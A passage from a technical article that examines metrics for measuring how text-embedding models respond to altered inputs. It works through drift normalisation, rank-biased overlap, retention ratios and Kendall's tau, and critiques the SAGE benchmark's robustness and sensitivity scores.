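A value of 0 means that the embeddings did not move, and a value of 1 means that an altered text is on average as far from its original as a random text would be.

To see why division works, suppose that all of a model's vectors share a common direction u, which makes up a fraction a of their squared length. The rest of each vector, g(x), has length one and is perpendicular to u:

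$$f(x)=\sqrt{a}\,u+\sqrt{1-a}\,g(x)$$

The shared part adds the same amount to every cosine and shrinks every difference:

$$1-\cos\big(f(x),f(y)\big)=(1-a)\big[1-\cos\big(g(x),g(y)\big)\big]$$

Both the drift and the distance between unrelated texts contain the factor (1 − a), so it cancels when the drift is divided by the distance. Suppose a model without a shared direction has a drift of 0.10 and a typical distance of 0.90. Adding a shared direction with a = 0.8 changes these to 0.02 and 0.18. Raw drift falls by 80%, but every text keeps the same neighbours in the same order, and the normalised drift is 0.11 in both cases.

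*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) corrects for the same problem by subtracting the baseline. It gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If two random words average 0.99, the word's own vectors are less alike than those of two random words, and subtracting the baseline gives a negative result, −0.04. However, subtraction does not make the sizes of the results comparable. In the example with the shared direction, the cosine between original and altered text exceeds the baseline by 0.80 before the shared direction is added and by 0.16 afterward.

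Dividing drift by the typical distance corrects fully only if the space has shrunk by the same factor everywhere. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models. Cosine worked best on models with evenly spread variance, including the fine-tuned embedding models in common use. Where a few dimensions held most of the variance, measures based on ranks or absolute differences did clearly better. These measures helped more when the most dominant dimension held a larger share of the variance (rank correlation 0.86). When a few dimensions dominate, both the drift and the typical distance depend mainly on them, so dividing one by the other cannot recover the changes in the remaining dimensions.

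The typical distance itself is also worth reporting. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) found that, across search models, the average cosine between pairs of texts was the clearest sign of vulnerability to surface changes in queries. A direction shared equally by all vectors could not cause this vulnerability, because it does not change rankings, so having vectors close together probably accompanies some other weakness. When Li and colleagues trained models to spread their vectors more evenly, robustness did not consistently improve.

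The divisor also depends on the texts. Sentences from a collection about one disease will be closer together than sentences from an encyclopedia, so the same drift gives a larger normalised figure in the medical collection. Normalised figures are comparable only if they come from the same texts.

Another remedy, proposed by Tacheny, is to fit an increasing function that converts each model's cosines to the human rating scale. Because the function never reverses the order of two pairs, search results stay the same. Among new pairs accepted at a raw cosine threshold of 0.8, people also rated 29% to 73% at 0.8 or more, depending on the model. After calibration, this share was 79% to 86%. The method needs rated pairs, and the calibrated values shifted on datasets with different rating instructions. Calibration is also least certain for very similar pairs, where the three functions that Tacheny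 tried gave different results. A text and its copy with one typo would usually be such a pair.

### Top-1 recovery

Top-1 recovery is the share of altered texts whose nearest neighbour, among N original texts, is their own original:

$$\text{Top-1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j}\cos\big(f(T(x_i)),f(x_j)\big)=i\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The measure uses the same pairs of texts as drift, with the originals also serving as the collection. Because only the order of the similarities matters, compressing all the cosines into a narrow range does not improve the score. This is why the measure separated BERT from SimCSE when the mean cosine did not. A model that gives every text the same vector would have a perfect drift of zero but would score only 1/N on this measure, the same as guessing.

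The result depends heavily on N and on which texts are in the pool. Adding candidates can only lower it, and a pool with many near-duplicates is much harder than one with a text on each of 3,000 subjects. The measure also doesn't distinguish between models when the changes are light. In the test by Heydari and colleagues, every model recovered nearly all the sentences until synonyms had replaced more than about 30% of the content words.

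Low scores are harder to interpret when the text has been changed heavily. With 90% of the content words masked, SimCSE recovered about 16% of the original sentences, but a human reader would also have little information to work from. Heydari and colleagues therefore describe their test as a measure of stability and do not claim that the altered sentences keep their original meaning.

Recovery also rewards a model for ignoring changes of meaning, because it tests only whether a text remains identifiable, which it can even when its meaning is reversed. In a pool of 3,000 sentences on different subjects, a search for "The horse is not white" will almost certainly find "The horse is white". If the altered texts included negations, this would count as a success.

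### Overlap of ranked lists

People who search usually look at more than one result, so measuring how much the ranked lists for the original and altered queries overlap is more informative than comparing only the top result. This requires a collection of documents but no judgments about which are relevant.

Overlap at k is the share of the top k results that appear in both lists. If two top-ten lists share five results, the overlap is 0.5. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of shared results by the number of distinct results across both lists, which gives 5/15, or about 0.33, for the same lists. Neither value depends on the order within the top k.

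Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account by measuring the overlap at every depth. Let $A_d$ be the share of items common to the top d of both lists. In the standard form, which *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) sets out,

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The persistence p, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights decline. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) explains p as the probability that an imaginary reader, scanning both lists from the top, continues from each rank to the next. On average, this reader looks at 1/(1 − p) ranks, which is 10 for p = 0.9 and 100 for p = 0.99. *Unsupervised Word Polysemy Quantification with Multiresolution Grids of Contextual Embeddings*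 (2020) used p = 0.98, which gave the top 50 positions 86% of the weight.

Suppose p is 0.9 and an edit swaps only the top two results. Then $A_1$ is 0 and every other $A_d$ is 1, so RBO is 0.90. If the edit instead swaps only the fourth and fifth results, $A_4$ is 0.75 and every other $A_d$ is 1, so RBO is 0.98. The overlap at 5 is 1 in both cases.

RBO's infinite sum has to be cut off in practice because real lists are finite. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) notes that a sum cut off at depth k is a lower bound, since any overlap further down could only raise it. With p = 0.99, two identical lists of 100 results score only 0.63 out of 1 unless the researcher rescales the sum or assumes something about the deeper ranks. A published RBO value therefore needs to come with p, the depth and an explanation of how the cut-off was handled.

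RBO overstates the damage from an edit when the new results are as good as the ones they replace. If 20 documents answer a question equally well and a paraphrase replaces the top ten with the other ten, RBO drops sharply but the user loses nothing. Conversely, a broken system that returns the same list for every query gets a perfect RBO of 1.

### Absolute drop and retention ratio

Task scores avoid both errors because they depend on whether the results are any good. The inputs are a labelled test set and the score s of the same system on the clean and altered versions of it. From these, researchers calculate the absolute drop and the retention ratio:

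$$\Delta=s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{altered}},\qquad r=\frac{s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

Some papers report the relative drop, 1 − r, as Li and colleagues do for altered search queries. For search, s is usually nDCG@10, which is highest when the most relevant documents are at the top of the first ten results.

An absolute drop in score can look small because the system's score was already low. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 search systems on questions that require reasoning. On clean queries, the embedding model Contriever scored 11.1 out of 100 and the stronger Diver scored 29.4. A loss of three points would be 27% of Contriever's score but 10% of Diver's.

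The retention ratio corrects for this but favours weak systems in another way. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) reports the nDCG@10 of four search systems on original queries and on conversational, semi-technical and keyword-style rewordings of them. One system uses only embeddings, another, SPLADE, matches words with learned weights, and the other two are hybrids that combine such methods. The means and retention ratios below are calculated from the published scores.

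| System | Original queries | Mean of three rewordings | Worst rewording | Mean retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank fusion (hybrid) | 0.828 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 92% |
| Embeddings alone | 0.780 | 0.732 | 0.690 | 94% |
| SPLADE | 0.720 | 0.684 | 0.618 | 95% |
| Projection fusion (hybrid) | 0.678 | 0.666 | 0.621 | 98% |

Ranking the systems by retention gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by their scores on reworded queries. Projection fusion has 98% retention but scores lower than rank fusion under all three rewordings. Its retention is also a mean of ratios, so the 8.8% increase in its score on keyword-style queries offsets losses elsewhere.

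The ratio can also mislead when a useless system would score above zero. In a classification task with two equally common categories, guessing gets 50% right. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% has a retention of 0.56, although it now does no better than guessing.

Averages over queries can hide large changes that cancel out. If a paraphrase raises the score of half the queries by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the absolute drop is zero and the retention ratio is 1. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) describes older search measures that address this, including the percentage of queries whose scores fall.

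The choice of average also affects the result. In their search test, Goel and colleagues altered the document collection in 18 ways and reported the harmonic mean of the 18 retention ratios, which gives low values more weight than the ordinary mean does. If 17 ratios were 0.9 and one was 0.1, the ordinary mean would be 0.86 and the harmonic mean 0.62.

### The worst result over a set of variants

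Worst-case scores apply the idea of worst-case drift to task results. They use the lowest result over a set V of variants, but there are two ways to calculate them. Let s(q, v) be the score for query q in variant v, and Q the number of queries:

$$W_{\text{set}}=\min_{v\in V}\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}s(q,v),\qquad W_{\text{query}}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\min_{v\in V}s(q,v)$$

$W_{\text{set}}$ is the average score under the kind of change that lowers that average most, as in the "worst rewording" column above. $W_{\text{query}}$ averages each query's score on its own worst variant, so it is never higher than $W_{\text{set}}$. Suppose one query scores 0.9 when conversational and 0.3 as keywords, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. $W_{\text{set}}$ is then 0.6 and $W_{\text{query}}$ is 0.3. When a paper reports "worst-case performance" without a formula, readers can't tell which of the two was measured.

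In the COVID study, ranking systems by their worst score instead of their mean reverses one comparison. SPLADE has a higher mean than projection fusion (0.684 against 0.666), but its worst score is 0.003 lower. That difference is too small to justify preferring either system.

Language-model evaluations show how much the two kinds of score can differ. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) describes RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark with ten paraphrases of each instruction, on which performance varied by up to 45% between equivalent prompts. The models tested generate text, so this result is only weak evidence about embeddings.

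A worst-case score is unreliable when one of the variants is faulty. If each paraphrase has a 5% chance of distorting the meaning, a set of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one distorted version, which may well produce the lowest score. That version would barely change an average over all ten. The paraphrases in RobustAlpacaEval were reviewed by hand, a check that matters far more for worst-case scores than for averages.

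### Kendall's tau between model rankings

Benchmarks mostly serve to choose between models, and for that purpose a drop matters only if it changes which model comes out ahead. Kendall's tau compares the ranking of n models on clean text with their ranking on altered text. For every pair of models, it records whether they are in the same order both times. With C pairs in the same order and D in the opposite order, and no ties,

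$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The share of pairs that changed order is (1 − τ)/2, so Frank and Afli's average τ of 0.555 on English datasets means that about 22% of model pairs swapped places. Some swaps could have come from chance, because a language model rewrites the texts anew in each run of their benchmark. They therefore also computed τ between repeated runs of the same transformation. The runs always agreed more with each other than with the clean ranking, so random variation in the rewriting was not the main cause of the swaps.

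Tau cannot detect a loss that all models share. If every model lost 20 points, tau would still be 1. It can also make trivial changes look serious, because a change in order between two models 0.1 points apart counts as much as one between two models 10 points apart.

Tau also depends on which models are compared. If a test compares three strong models and two adjacent ones swap places, tau is 0.33. Adding seven much weaker models that keep their order raises it to 0.96, even though the same two strong models still swap places. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) notes that tau also gives every rank the same importance and requires both rankings to contain the same items. For these reasons, it recommends RBO when the top of the list matters most.

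### Ranking changes and brittleness in CLIP

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, combined drift and RBO in a single score. CLIP models have one encoder for text and one for images, both trained on captioned images so that a caption's vector is close to its picture's. Because these text encoders learned to match text with images, the study's results do not apply directly to models that compare texts with texts.

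Tran and Rossetto tested seven models. Five were standard CLIP models of different sizes, trained on different parts of the LAION collection of captioned images. One of these five, LAION5B, had a multilingual text encoder. The sixth model, FARE2-H14, had extra training on character-level changes. The seventh, EVA02-L14, used the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 as its text encoder.

The queries were 190 descriptions of places, objects and actions from the video-search task of TRECVID, an evaluation series for video retrieval. Each model ranked about a million still frames, one from each shot in a video collection. The researchers then changed the queries in three ways:

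- lexical: case, punctuation, typos, and added, deleted or replaced characters
- syntactic: only the nouns or keywords, with or without shuffling their order
- semantic: synonyms and paraphrases

They defined instability as 1 − RBO with p = 0.99, comparing the frames ranked for the original query with those for the altered one. The RBO formula printed in the paper cannot have produced the results, because it divides each term by the depth a second time. Two identical rankings would then score about 0.05, and instability could never fall below 0.95. The paper's statistical model gives a baseline instability of 0.568, which suggests that the software used the standard formula.

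Lexical changes disturbed the rankings least. Changing case had no effect on most models, but adding a full stop at the end of a query changed the results. Syntactic changes had a larger effect. Shuffling the words mattered less than reducing the query to its nouns or keywords, which suggests that CLIP makes little use of word order. Synonyms and paraphrases also left very little overlap between the original and new results. EVA02-L14 was the most stable under these changes but did poorly on syntactic ones. Overall, EVA02-L14, FARE2-H14 and LAION5B were significantly more stable than the other models.

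Some of this instability is reasonable. Reducing a query to its nouns removes the actions and colours, so the returned frames should change if the system uses those words. Changed results are stronger evidence of a flaw when the edit only alters punctuation or paraphrases the query, because a user would expect the same results.

Instability rose with the distance that the query vector moved, but the slope differed between models. To capture that difference, Tran and Rossetto defined a brittleness score:

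$$B=\log\frac{I\,d_{\text{inter}}}{d_{\text{intra}}}$$

Here I is the instability. The intra-query distance, $d_{\text{intra}}$, is the drift between a query and its altered version, and the inter-query distance, $d_{\text{inter}}$, is the average cosine distance between different original queries. Dividing $d_{\text{intra}}$ by $d_{\text{inter}}$ gives the normalised drift described earlier, so B is the logarithm of instability per unit of normalised drift.

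This score reversed the order of the types of query edit. Lexical edits changed the ranking least but had the highest brittleness, because they hardly moved the vector. EVA02-L14 and FARE2-H14 were the least brittle models. LAION5B was among the more stable models but was very brittle.

### Is brittleness what a user wants to know?

An invented example shows how a stable model can come out as brittle. Both models below have an inter-query distance of 0.60:

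| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instability | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Intra-query distance | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Normalised drift | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Ratio inside the logarithm | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| B (natural logarithm) | 1.28 | −0.11 |

Model 1 is the more brittle of the two, but its rankings change less. People typing queries see only the rankings, so Model 1 is the better choice for them if both models are equally accurate on clean queries.

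The score can also improve without any benefit to the user. If an edit moved Model 1's vector by 0.30 instead of 0.05 but changed its rankings by the same amount, the ratio would fall from 3.6 to 0.6. Model 1 would then appear less brittle than Model 2 only because its embeddings had become less stable.

Tran and Rossetto argue that a model with low instability and high brittleness is especially vulnerable to typos and changes of case. This could be true of edits outside the test. If a heavier typo moved Model 1's vector as far as Model 2's moved in the test, Model 1's rankings might change more than Model 2's did. But the heavier typo might move Model 1's vector only slightly, as the tested typos did. Measuring the instability caused by heavier typos would settle the question.

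The score is more useful to developers because it helps them locate a problem. In Model 1, a tiny movement of the query vector is enough to reorder the results, which suggests that many frames have nearly the same similarity to the query. A developer might try to spread those frames out. In Model 2, the query vector moves a long way, so training on altered queries is the more obvious remedy.

Even for diagnosis, comparisons between small and large edits need care, because the formula tends to give small edits higher scores. Instability cannot exceed 1, while drift can keep growing after the rankings have nothing in common. Cosine distance adds to this bias. A cosine distance of 0.16 is sixteen times a distance of 0.01, but the vector has moved only four times as far in a straight line. If instability rose in proportion to that movement, the larger edit would have four times the instability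 but a quarter of the brittleness ratio. The high brittleness of lexical edits in the CLIP study may therefore come partly from the formula. Comparing edits that move the vector by similar amounts would reduce this bias.

The score is also undefined when an edit leaves the vector unchanged, as a change of case does in most of these models. Instability and drift are then both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero, even though an unchanged vector is the ideal result.

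*PRSM* (2025) proposes a measure closer to a user's experience. It compares CLIP's results for pairs of paraphrases and combines the stability of the whole ranking with the consistency of the retrieved images. It does not measure whether the images are the right ones, so a buyer comparing search systems would also need a task score on the altered queries.

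## The SAGE robustness score and what it measures

In the SAGE benchmark, text-embedding-3-small had the best clustering score and the worst robustness score, 0.011 out of 1. To measure robustness, Goel and colleagues alter a document in several ways and check whether the altered copies fall in a prescribed order of similarity to the original. The score does not measure drift or a drop in task performance. From the published numbers, it appears that none of the tested systems could realistically have scored above 0.33.

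### The prescribed order

The test uses documents that come with a summary: 3,269 US bills, 11,490 news articles and 33,772 biomedical papers. The bills average 1,382 words and the news articles 781 tokens. Goel and colleagues call the biomedical papers abstracts, but they report an average of 4,227 words, which is the length of a full article.

Each document has six altered copies. Three contain superficial changes, which are supposed to preserve the meaning:

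- random capitals, which affect 25% of characters
- deletion of every tenth character, with an exception that keeps the spaces between words
- digits for vowels, as in "Th3 h0rs3 1s wh1t3"

The other three contain changes that SAGE treats as semantic:

- negation toggling
- shuffling all the sentences
- shuffling all the words

The main text gives synonym replacement and factual modification as examples of the two groups, but neither is among the six edits. The appendix on robustness lists only the two kinds of shuffling as semantic changes. Negation toggling is named in the appendix on SAGE's search task, which reuses the same edits.

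Write s(y) for the similarity between the original and another text y. Let N be the set of three superficial copies, M the set of three semantic copies and z the summary. The conditions are:

$$\text{superficial over summary:}\quad \min_{y\in N}s(y)>s(z)$$

$$\text{summary over semantic:}\quad s(z)>\max_{y\in M}s(y)$$

$$\text{superficial over semantic:}\quad \min_{y\in N}s(y)>\max_{y\in M}s(y)$$

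"Superficial over semantic" is Koomullil's worst-case condition with a different set of edits. The summary adds a reference point between the two groups.

### Four measures without embeddings

Besides the embedding models, Goel and colleagues tested four classical metrics, which compare the texts directly:

- **Levenshtein ratio** aligns two texts character by character. It is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the texts.
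- **Jaccard similarity** applies the Jaccard coefficient, used earlier for lists of search results, to the distinct tokens in the two texts.
- **ROUGE** measures overlap in short sequences of tokens. SAGE averages the score for single tokens and the score for pairs of neighbouring tokens.
- **BM25** is a standard search formula. It adds up a weight for every shared word, gives rare words more weight, and adjusts for repetition and document length.

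None of these metrics has any information about meaning. Treating whole words as tokens, three of them give the following similarities to "The horse is white":

| Altered sentence | Levenshtein | Jaccard | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hrose is white | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| The horse is not white | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| white horse The is | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Jaccard similarity and BM25 both ignore word order, so Jaccard gives the shuffled sentence a score of 1. Jaccard and ROUGE give the negated sentence a higher similarity to the original than they give the sentence with the typo.

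### The published scores

The robustness score is the unweighted average over the three collections, so the 3,269 bills count as much as the 33,772 papers. The last column below shows that score multiplied by three, which is more informative.

| System | Bills | News | Papers | Robustness score | Score × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 (Google) | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.298 | 0.319 | 96% |
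| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.311 | 0.295 | 0.123 | 0.243 | 73% |
| voyage-3-large (Voyage) | 0.316 | 0.324 | 0.047 | 0.229 | 69% |
| embed-v4.0 (Cohere) | 0.164 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 21% |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 3% |
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.333 | 100% |
| BM25 | 0.256 | 0.260 | 0.333 | 0.283 | 85% |
| ROUGE | 0.225 | 0.145 | 0.163 | 0.178 | 53% |
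| Jaccard similarity | 0.185 | 0.174 | 0.128 | 0.163 | 49% |

The Levenshtein ratio, which only matches characters, gets the highest SAGE robustness score. This is odd for a benchmark of semantic understanding, and is a reason to examine how the score works.

### All conditions at once, or their average?

Goel and colleagues define the score in two incompatible ways. In their main text, it is the percentage of documents that satisfy all three conditions. In their appendix, it is the average of the percentages of documents that satisfy each condition. If every document satisfied "superficial over summary" and none satisfied the other two conditions, the score would be 0 under the main text's definition and 0.333 under the appendix's.

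The published scores are enough to choose between these rules, because the Levenshtein ratio of a short text and a long one has a hard upper limit. The number of matching characters cannot exceed the length of the shorter text. For a document of length |x| and a summary of length |z|, therefore,

$$s(z)\le\frac{2|z|}{|x|+|z|}$$

The average news summary has 56 tokens and the average article 781, which limits the Levenshtein ratio between them to about 0.13. An article with a few toggled negations has a ratio well above 0.9 with the original, so the "summary over semantic" condition is false for practically every news article. If all three conditions had to hold at once, the Levenshtein ratio should score zero on news, but its published score is 0.333.

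Jaccard similarity leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. Shuffling a document barely changes its set of tokens, so the shuffled version has a similarity near 1 with the original, while the summary's similarity is much lower. The joint percentage should again be about zero, but the published score is 0.163.

The scores in the table are therefore almost certainly averages of three percentages. This inference from the published numbers could be checked against the code that Goel and colleagues link from their paper.

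The appendix is also ambiguous about how similarities are compared. It mentions averaging them within each group of edits, but the conditions require every superficial copy to have a higher similarity than every semantic one. The Levenshtein ratio suggests the stricter version. Shuffling lowers this ratio a great deal, so under averaging, the mean for the three semantic edits would probably fall below the mean for the superficial ones. "Superficial over semantic" would then hold for most documents, and the score would be near 0.67.

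### A practical ceiling of one third

Negation toggling makes two of the three conditions nearly impossible to meet in a long document. If toggling changed one word in every sentence, an average bill (46 sentences) would keep about 97% of its words and an average paper (203 sentences) about 95%. By contrast, the superficial edits damage half or more of the words, and the summary leaves out over nine tenths of a typical article or paper. Any measure that responds to wording will place the negated copy closest to the original, so both "summary over semantic" and "superficial over semantic" fail, however the shuffled copies score.

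This leaves "superficial over summary" as the only condition that can be met in practice, and a system that always meets it scores one third. The table fits this explanation closely, since none of its 27 scores for single collections is above 0.335 and seven are within 0.01 of one third. Higher scores are still possible. The Levenshtein ratio scores slightly above one third on bills, so another condition must have held for at least a few bills in a thousand.

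A similarity measure could rank the negated document below the summary, but whether it should depends on the task, as it did for the negated horse sentence. A fact-checker would prefer the true summary, but someone searching for bills on water rights would want the altered bill. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) makes this distinction in its list of text edits, where negating a positive clause changes a text's sentiment but not its topic. SAGE uses one general-purpose similarity score and judges that score by the fact-checker's standard.

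Evidence from short texts suggests that many embedding models respond weakly to negation, although in principle they could respond much more strongly than the number of changed words would imply. Cao found that many models place a negated sentence closer to the original than they place a paraphrase, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports an example in which the GTE-large model placed a reference answer very close to its negation. In a thousand-word document, pooling dilutes the effect of a negation further.

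Goel and colleagues report a 67% failure rate for the most robust approach and conclude that using embedding models in noisy settings without safeguards is premature. The ceiling accounts for that figure. Their most robust approach is the Levenshtein ratio, and the 67% comes from the two conditions it can hardly ever meet. The failure rate would be the same even if the superficial changes caused no trouble.

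### What a score of 0.011 means

Because the score is an average of three conditions, no condition can have held for a share of documents larger than three times the score. For text-embedding-3-small, "superficial over summary" therefore held for at most about 3% of documents, averaged over the collections. The upper limits for the individual collections are about 9% for bills, 0.3% for news and 1% for papers. For gemini-embedding-001, the condition held for about 96% of documents if the other two conditions never held.

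The low score is therefore not just an effect of the ceiling. For nearly every document, text-embedding-3-small placed at least one noisy copy farther from the original than it placed the summary. Three other embedding models usually did better on bills and news, where the gap is too large to be due to chance in sampling. But the score does not show how far the noise moved the embeddings.

The comparison depends on the summary as much as on the noise. Suppose noise moves embeddings by 0.20 in one model and 0.25 in another. If summaries lie 0.15 from their documents in the first model and 0.30 in the second, the first model fails on every document and the second passes on all of them, even though noise moves the first model's embeddings less. Placing a summary near its document is usually good for search, and HTEB counts it as robustness, but SAGE can penalise a model for it.

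An ordering also doesn't measure how far apart two similarities are. If noisy copies had a similarity of 0.79 and summaries 0.80 throughout a collection, the condition would hold for 0% of documents. Raising the noisy copies to 0.81 would make it 100%. The difference between 3% for text-embedding-3-small and 73% for text-embedding-3-large could therefore come from a large difference in drift or from a modest one near this threshold. Publishing the similarities would show which explanation is correct.

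The condition also requires all three noisy copies to score higher than the summary. A model that withstands changes to capitals and deletions but not replacing vowels with digits would fail every time. Goel and colleagues do not report results for each edit separately, so the score of 0.011 cannot show that text-embedding-3-small is fragile to typos in particular.

Four of the five embedding models did worst on papers, and voyage-3-large fell from about 97% on news to 14% on papers. This may be partly due to the summaries. A paper's summary averages 277 words and probably uses the paper's own technical terms, so it may lie closer to the full text than a news summary does. That would make it harder for a noisy copy to be closer to the full text than the summary is.

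Input limits may also affect the score. Google's model accepts about 2,048 tokens, less than half of an average paper. OpenAI's models accept about 8,192, which is enough for a clean copy of an average paper but perhaps not for a noisy one. At the rate that Peters and Martins measured for GPT-3.5 on heavily misspelled English, the average paper's 4,227 words would become about 9,400 tokens. Goel and colleagues do not describe how they handled texts over the limit. If the software cut off the excess, the original and the noisy copy would cover different amounts of the paper, and shuffling the sentences would change which ones the model received.

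### Are the edits what their labels say?

Goel and colleagues cite typos, formatting errors and scanning errors as the reason for the superficial edits, but the edits change much more of the text than ordinary typing mistakes do. Deleting every tenth character removes a letter from about half of five-letter words. Capitalising each character with a probability of 25% changes about 76% of lowercase five-letter words. Replacing four of the five vowels with digits changes nearly every English word, with exceptions such as "but" and "try".

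Even in the mostly Twitter-based dataset described earlier, only about 7% of the English words were noisy. *SenTest* (2023), an earlier robustness test for sentence embeddings, put keyboard errors in 5% of the words. SAGE's deletion edit alone damages about ten times as many. A person can still read the text, but a model that fails on it may cope well with a normal document that has a few mistakes. Replacing vowels with digits mostly resembles deliberate obfuscation, the kind people use to get past a word filter. Scanning also confuses "o" with "0", but not at every occurrence.

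Sentence shuffling is a doubtful example of a change that alters meaning. A bill is largely a list of provisions, many of which mean the same in any order. Shuffling damages a news article more, because pronouns lose their referents and the sequence of events becomes unclear, but a patient reader could still recover most of the facts. The summary of an average paper has about 7% as many words as the paper. It is hard to justify requiring such a short summary to be more similar to the original than a shuffled copy that keeps every sentence.

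Word shuffling changes meaning more clearly, since a reader can no longer tell who did what. But it leaves a list of words that still reveals the topic, rather than a text with another meaning, so placing it near the original is sensible when sorting documents by topic. A better set of semantic edits would produce fluent documents with different claims, changing enough claims to matter in a text of a thousand words.

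### The separate sensitivity score

SAGE also measures what it calls information sensitivity, using two edits on documents from six collections. One inserts Lorem ipsum, the dummy Latin text that designers use as filler, at the beginning, middle or end of a document. Its length is 15%, 50% or 100% of the original. The other edit removes a continuous stretch of 15%, 50% or 90% of the tokens. Goel and colleagues compare each similarity with a target that depends only on the proportion p:

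$$s_{\text{target}}(p)=1-\frac{p}{1+p}=\frac{1}{1+p}$$

The score is one minus the average absolute difference between the measured similarity and this target. Jaccard similarity scored highest, at 0.905, and the best embedding models, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, scored 0.794. Goel and colleagues read this as evidence that word-matching measures detect changes in information better than embeddings do.

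The target curve gives Jaccard similarity that advantage. If an edit inserts pn tokens into a document of n tokens, the original makes up 1/(1 + p) of the new text, which is exactly the target. Jaccard similarity is the same quantity calculated from distinct tokens, so one would expect it to score well on inserted text, and it scored 0.941 to 0.974.

The Levenshtein ratio is about 2/(2 + p), where p is the inserted length as a fraction of the original length, because inserting text leaves every original character matched. Comparing this ratio with the target at the three insertion lengths predicts a score of 0.88, and the published scores range from 0.838 to 0.883. ROUGE's single-token overlap follows the same formula, and its scores range from 0.881 to 0.888. These results depend on length and hardly at all on what the documents contain.

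The curve has no such justification for removed text. At p = 0.9, only a tenth of the document remains, but the target similarity is still 0.53, slightly higher than the 0.50 target for a complete document followed by an equal amount of filler. As the removed share approaches 100%, the target approaches 0.5, even though almost nothing is left to compare.

A measure can also score well without responding to the edits at all. The rows marked "calculated" below show the results of applying the published formula to a measure that gives every pair of texts the same similarity.

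| Measure | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.905 |
| Constant similarity of 0.67 (calculated) | 0.88 |
| ROUGE | 0.875 |
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.857 |
| text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large | 0.794 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.789 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.757 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.725 |
| Constant similarity of 1 (calculated) | 0.68 |
| BM25 | 0.673 |

A constant similarity of 0.67 would beat every system except Jaccard similarity, although Goel and colleagues state that flat responses score poorly. The embedding models lose points mainly if their cosines stay too high. On inserted text, gemini-embedding-001 had an average error of about 0.30. If all its errors were overestimates, its similarities averaged about 0.98. A narrow range of cosines would produce this result even if the model ranked light, medium and heavy edits correctly every time. Correlating similarity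 with the amount of inserted or removed text would test the ranking directly and give a constant measure no credit.

The sensitivity score also has little to do with sensitivity as defined earlier, which is how much an embedding changes when the meaning changes. Filler text doesn't change a document's meaning. If a scan adds pages of boilerplate to a bill, an operator may want the embedding to stay the same so that the bill remains easy to find.

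### Word order and syntax

SAGE's robustness scores contain almost no information about word order, because the negated copy alone usually makes both conditions involving semantic edits fail. Other studies test word order directly, mostly with single sentences.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of the early tests, in *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?*. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite sentences from six datasets and rate how similar each result was to the original. One set of rewrites changed the structure, for example from active to passive. Another changed the relations between the things mentioned, for example from "Tom likes Taylor Swift" to "Taylor Swift likes Tom". Each set had 9,224 pairs. The best of twelve models, Sentence-T5-XL, reached a Spearman correlation with ChatGPT's ratings of 0.23 on structural changes and 0.42 on relational ones. OpenAI's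 text-embedding-ada-002 reached 0.18 and 0.25.

The structural result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most structural changes keep the meaning, so most ratings should be high, and a correlation is low when the ratings barely vary. In the only worked example Zhang and colleagues print, both structural rewrites are rated 4, while the relational rewrite is rated 1. The relational correlations are therefore more informative, although ChatGPT supplied both the sentences and the ratings. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on a standard STS dataset, but that doesn't show that they would agree on sentences with swapped roles.

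Zhang and colleagues also retrained an embedding model, SBERT, after swapping the relations in the second sentence of each training pair and keeping the human ratings unchanged. In effect, this trained the model to ignore roles, meaning who did what to whom. It scored 85.2 on ordinary STS pairs, compared with 86.2 after normal training. The STS test evidently has few pairs whose rating depends on roles, so a high score does not show that a model represents them.

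The same is true of much ordinary text. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) contrasts "the ball was kicked by the boy" with "the chef was pushed by the painter". Readers can use common sense to tell who did the kicking in the first sentence, even if the words are in random order, but they need syntax to tell who did the pushing in the second. A model trained mostly on sentences like the first has little need to represent roles precisely.

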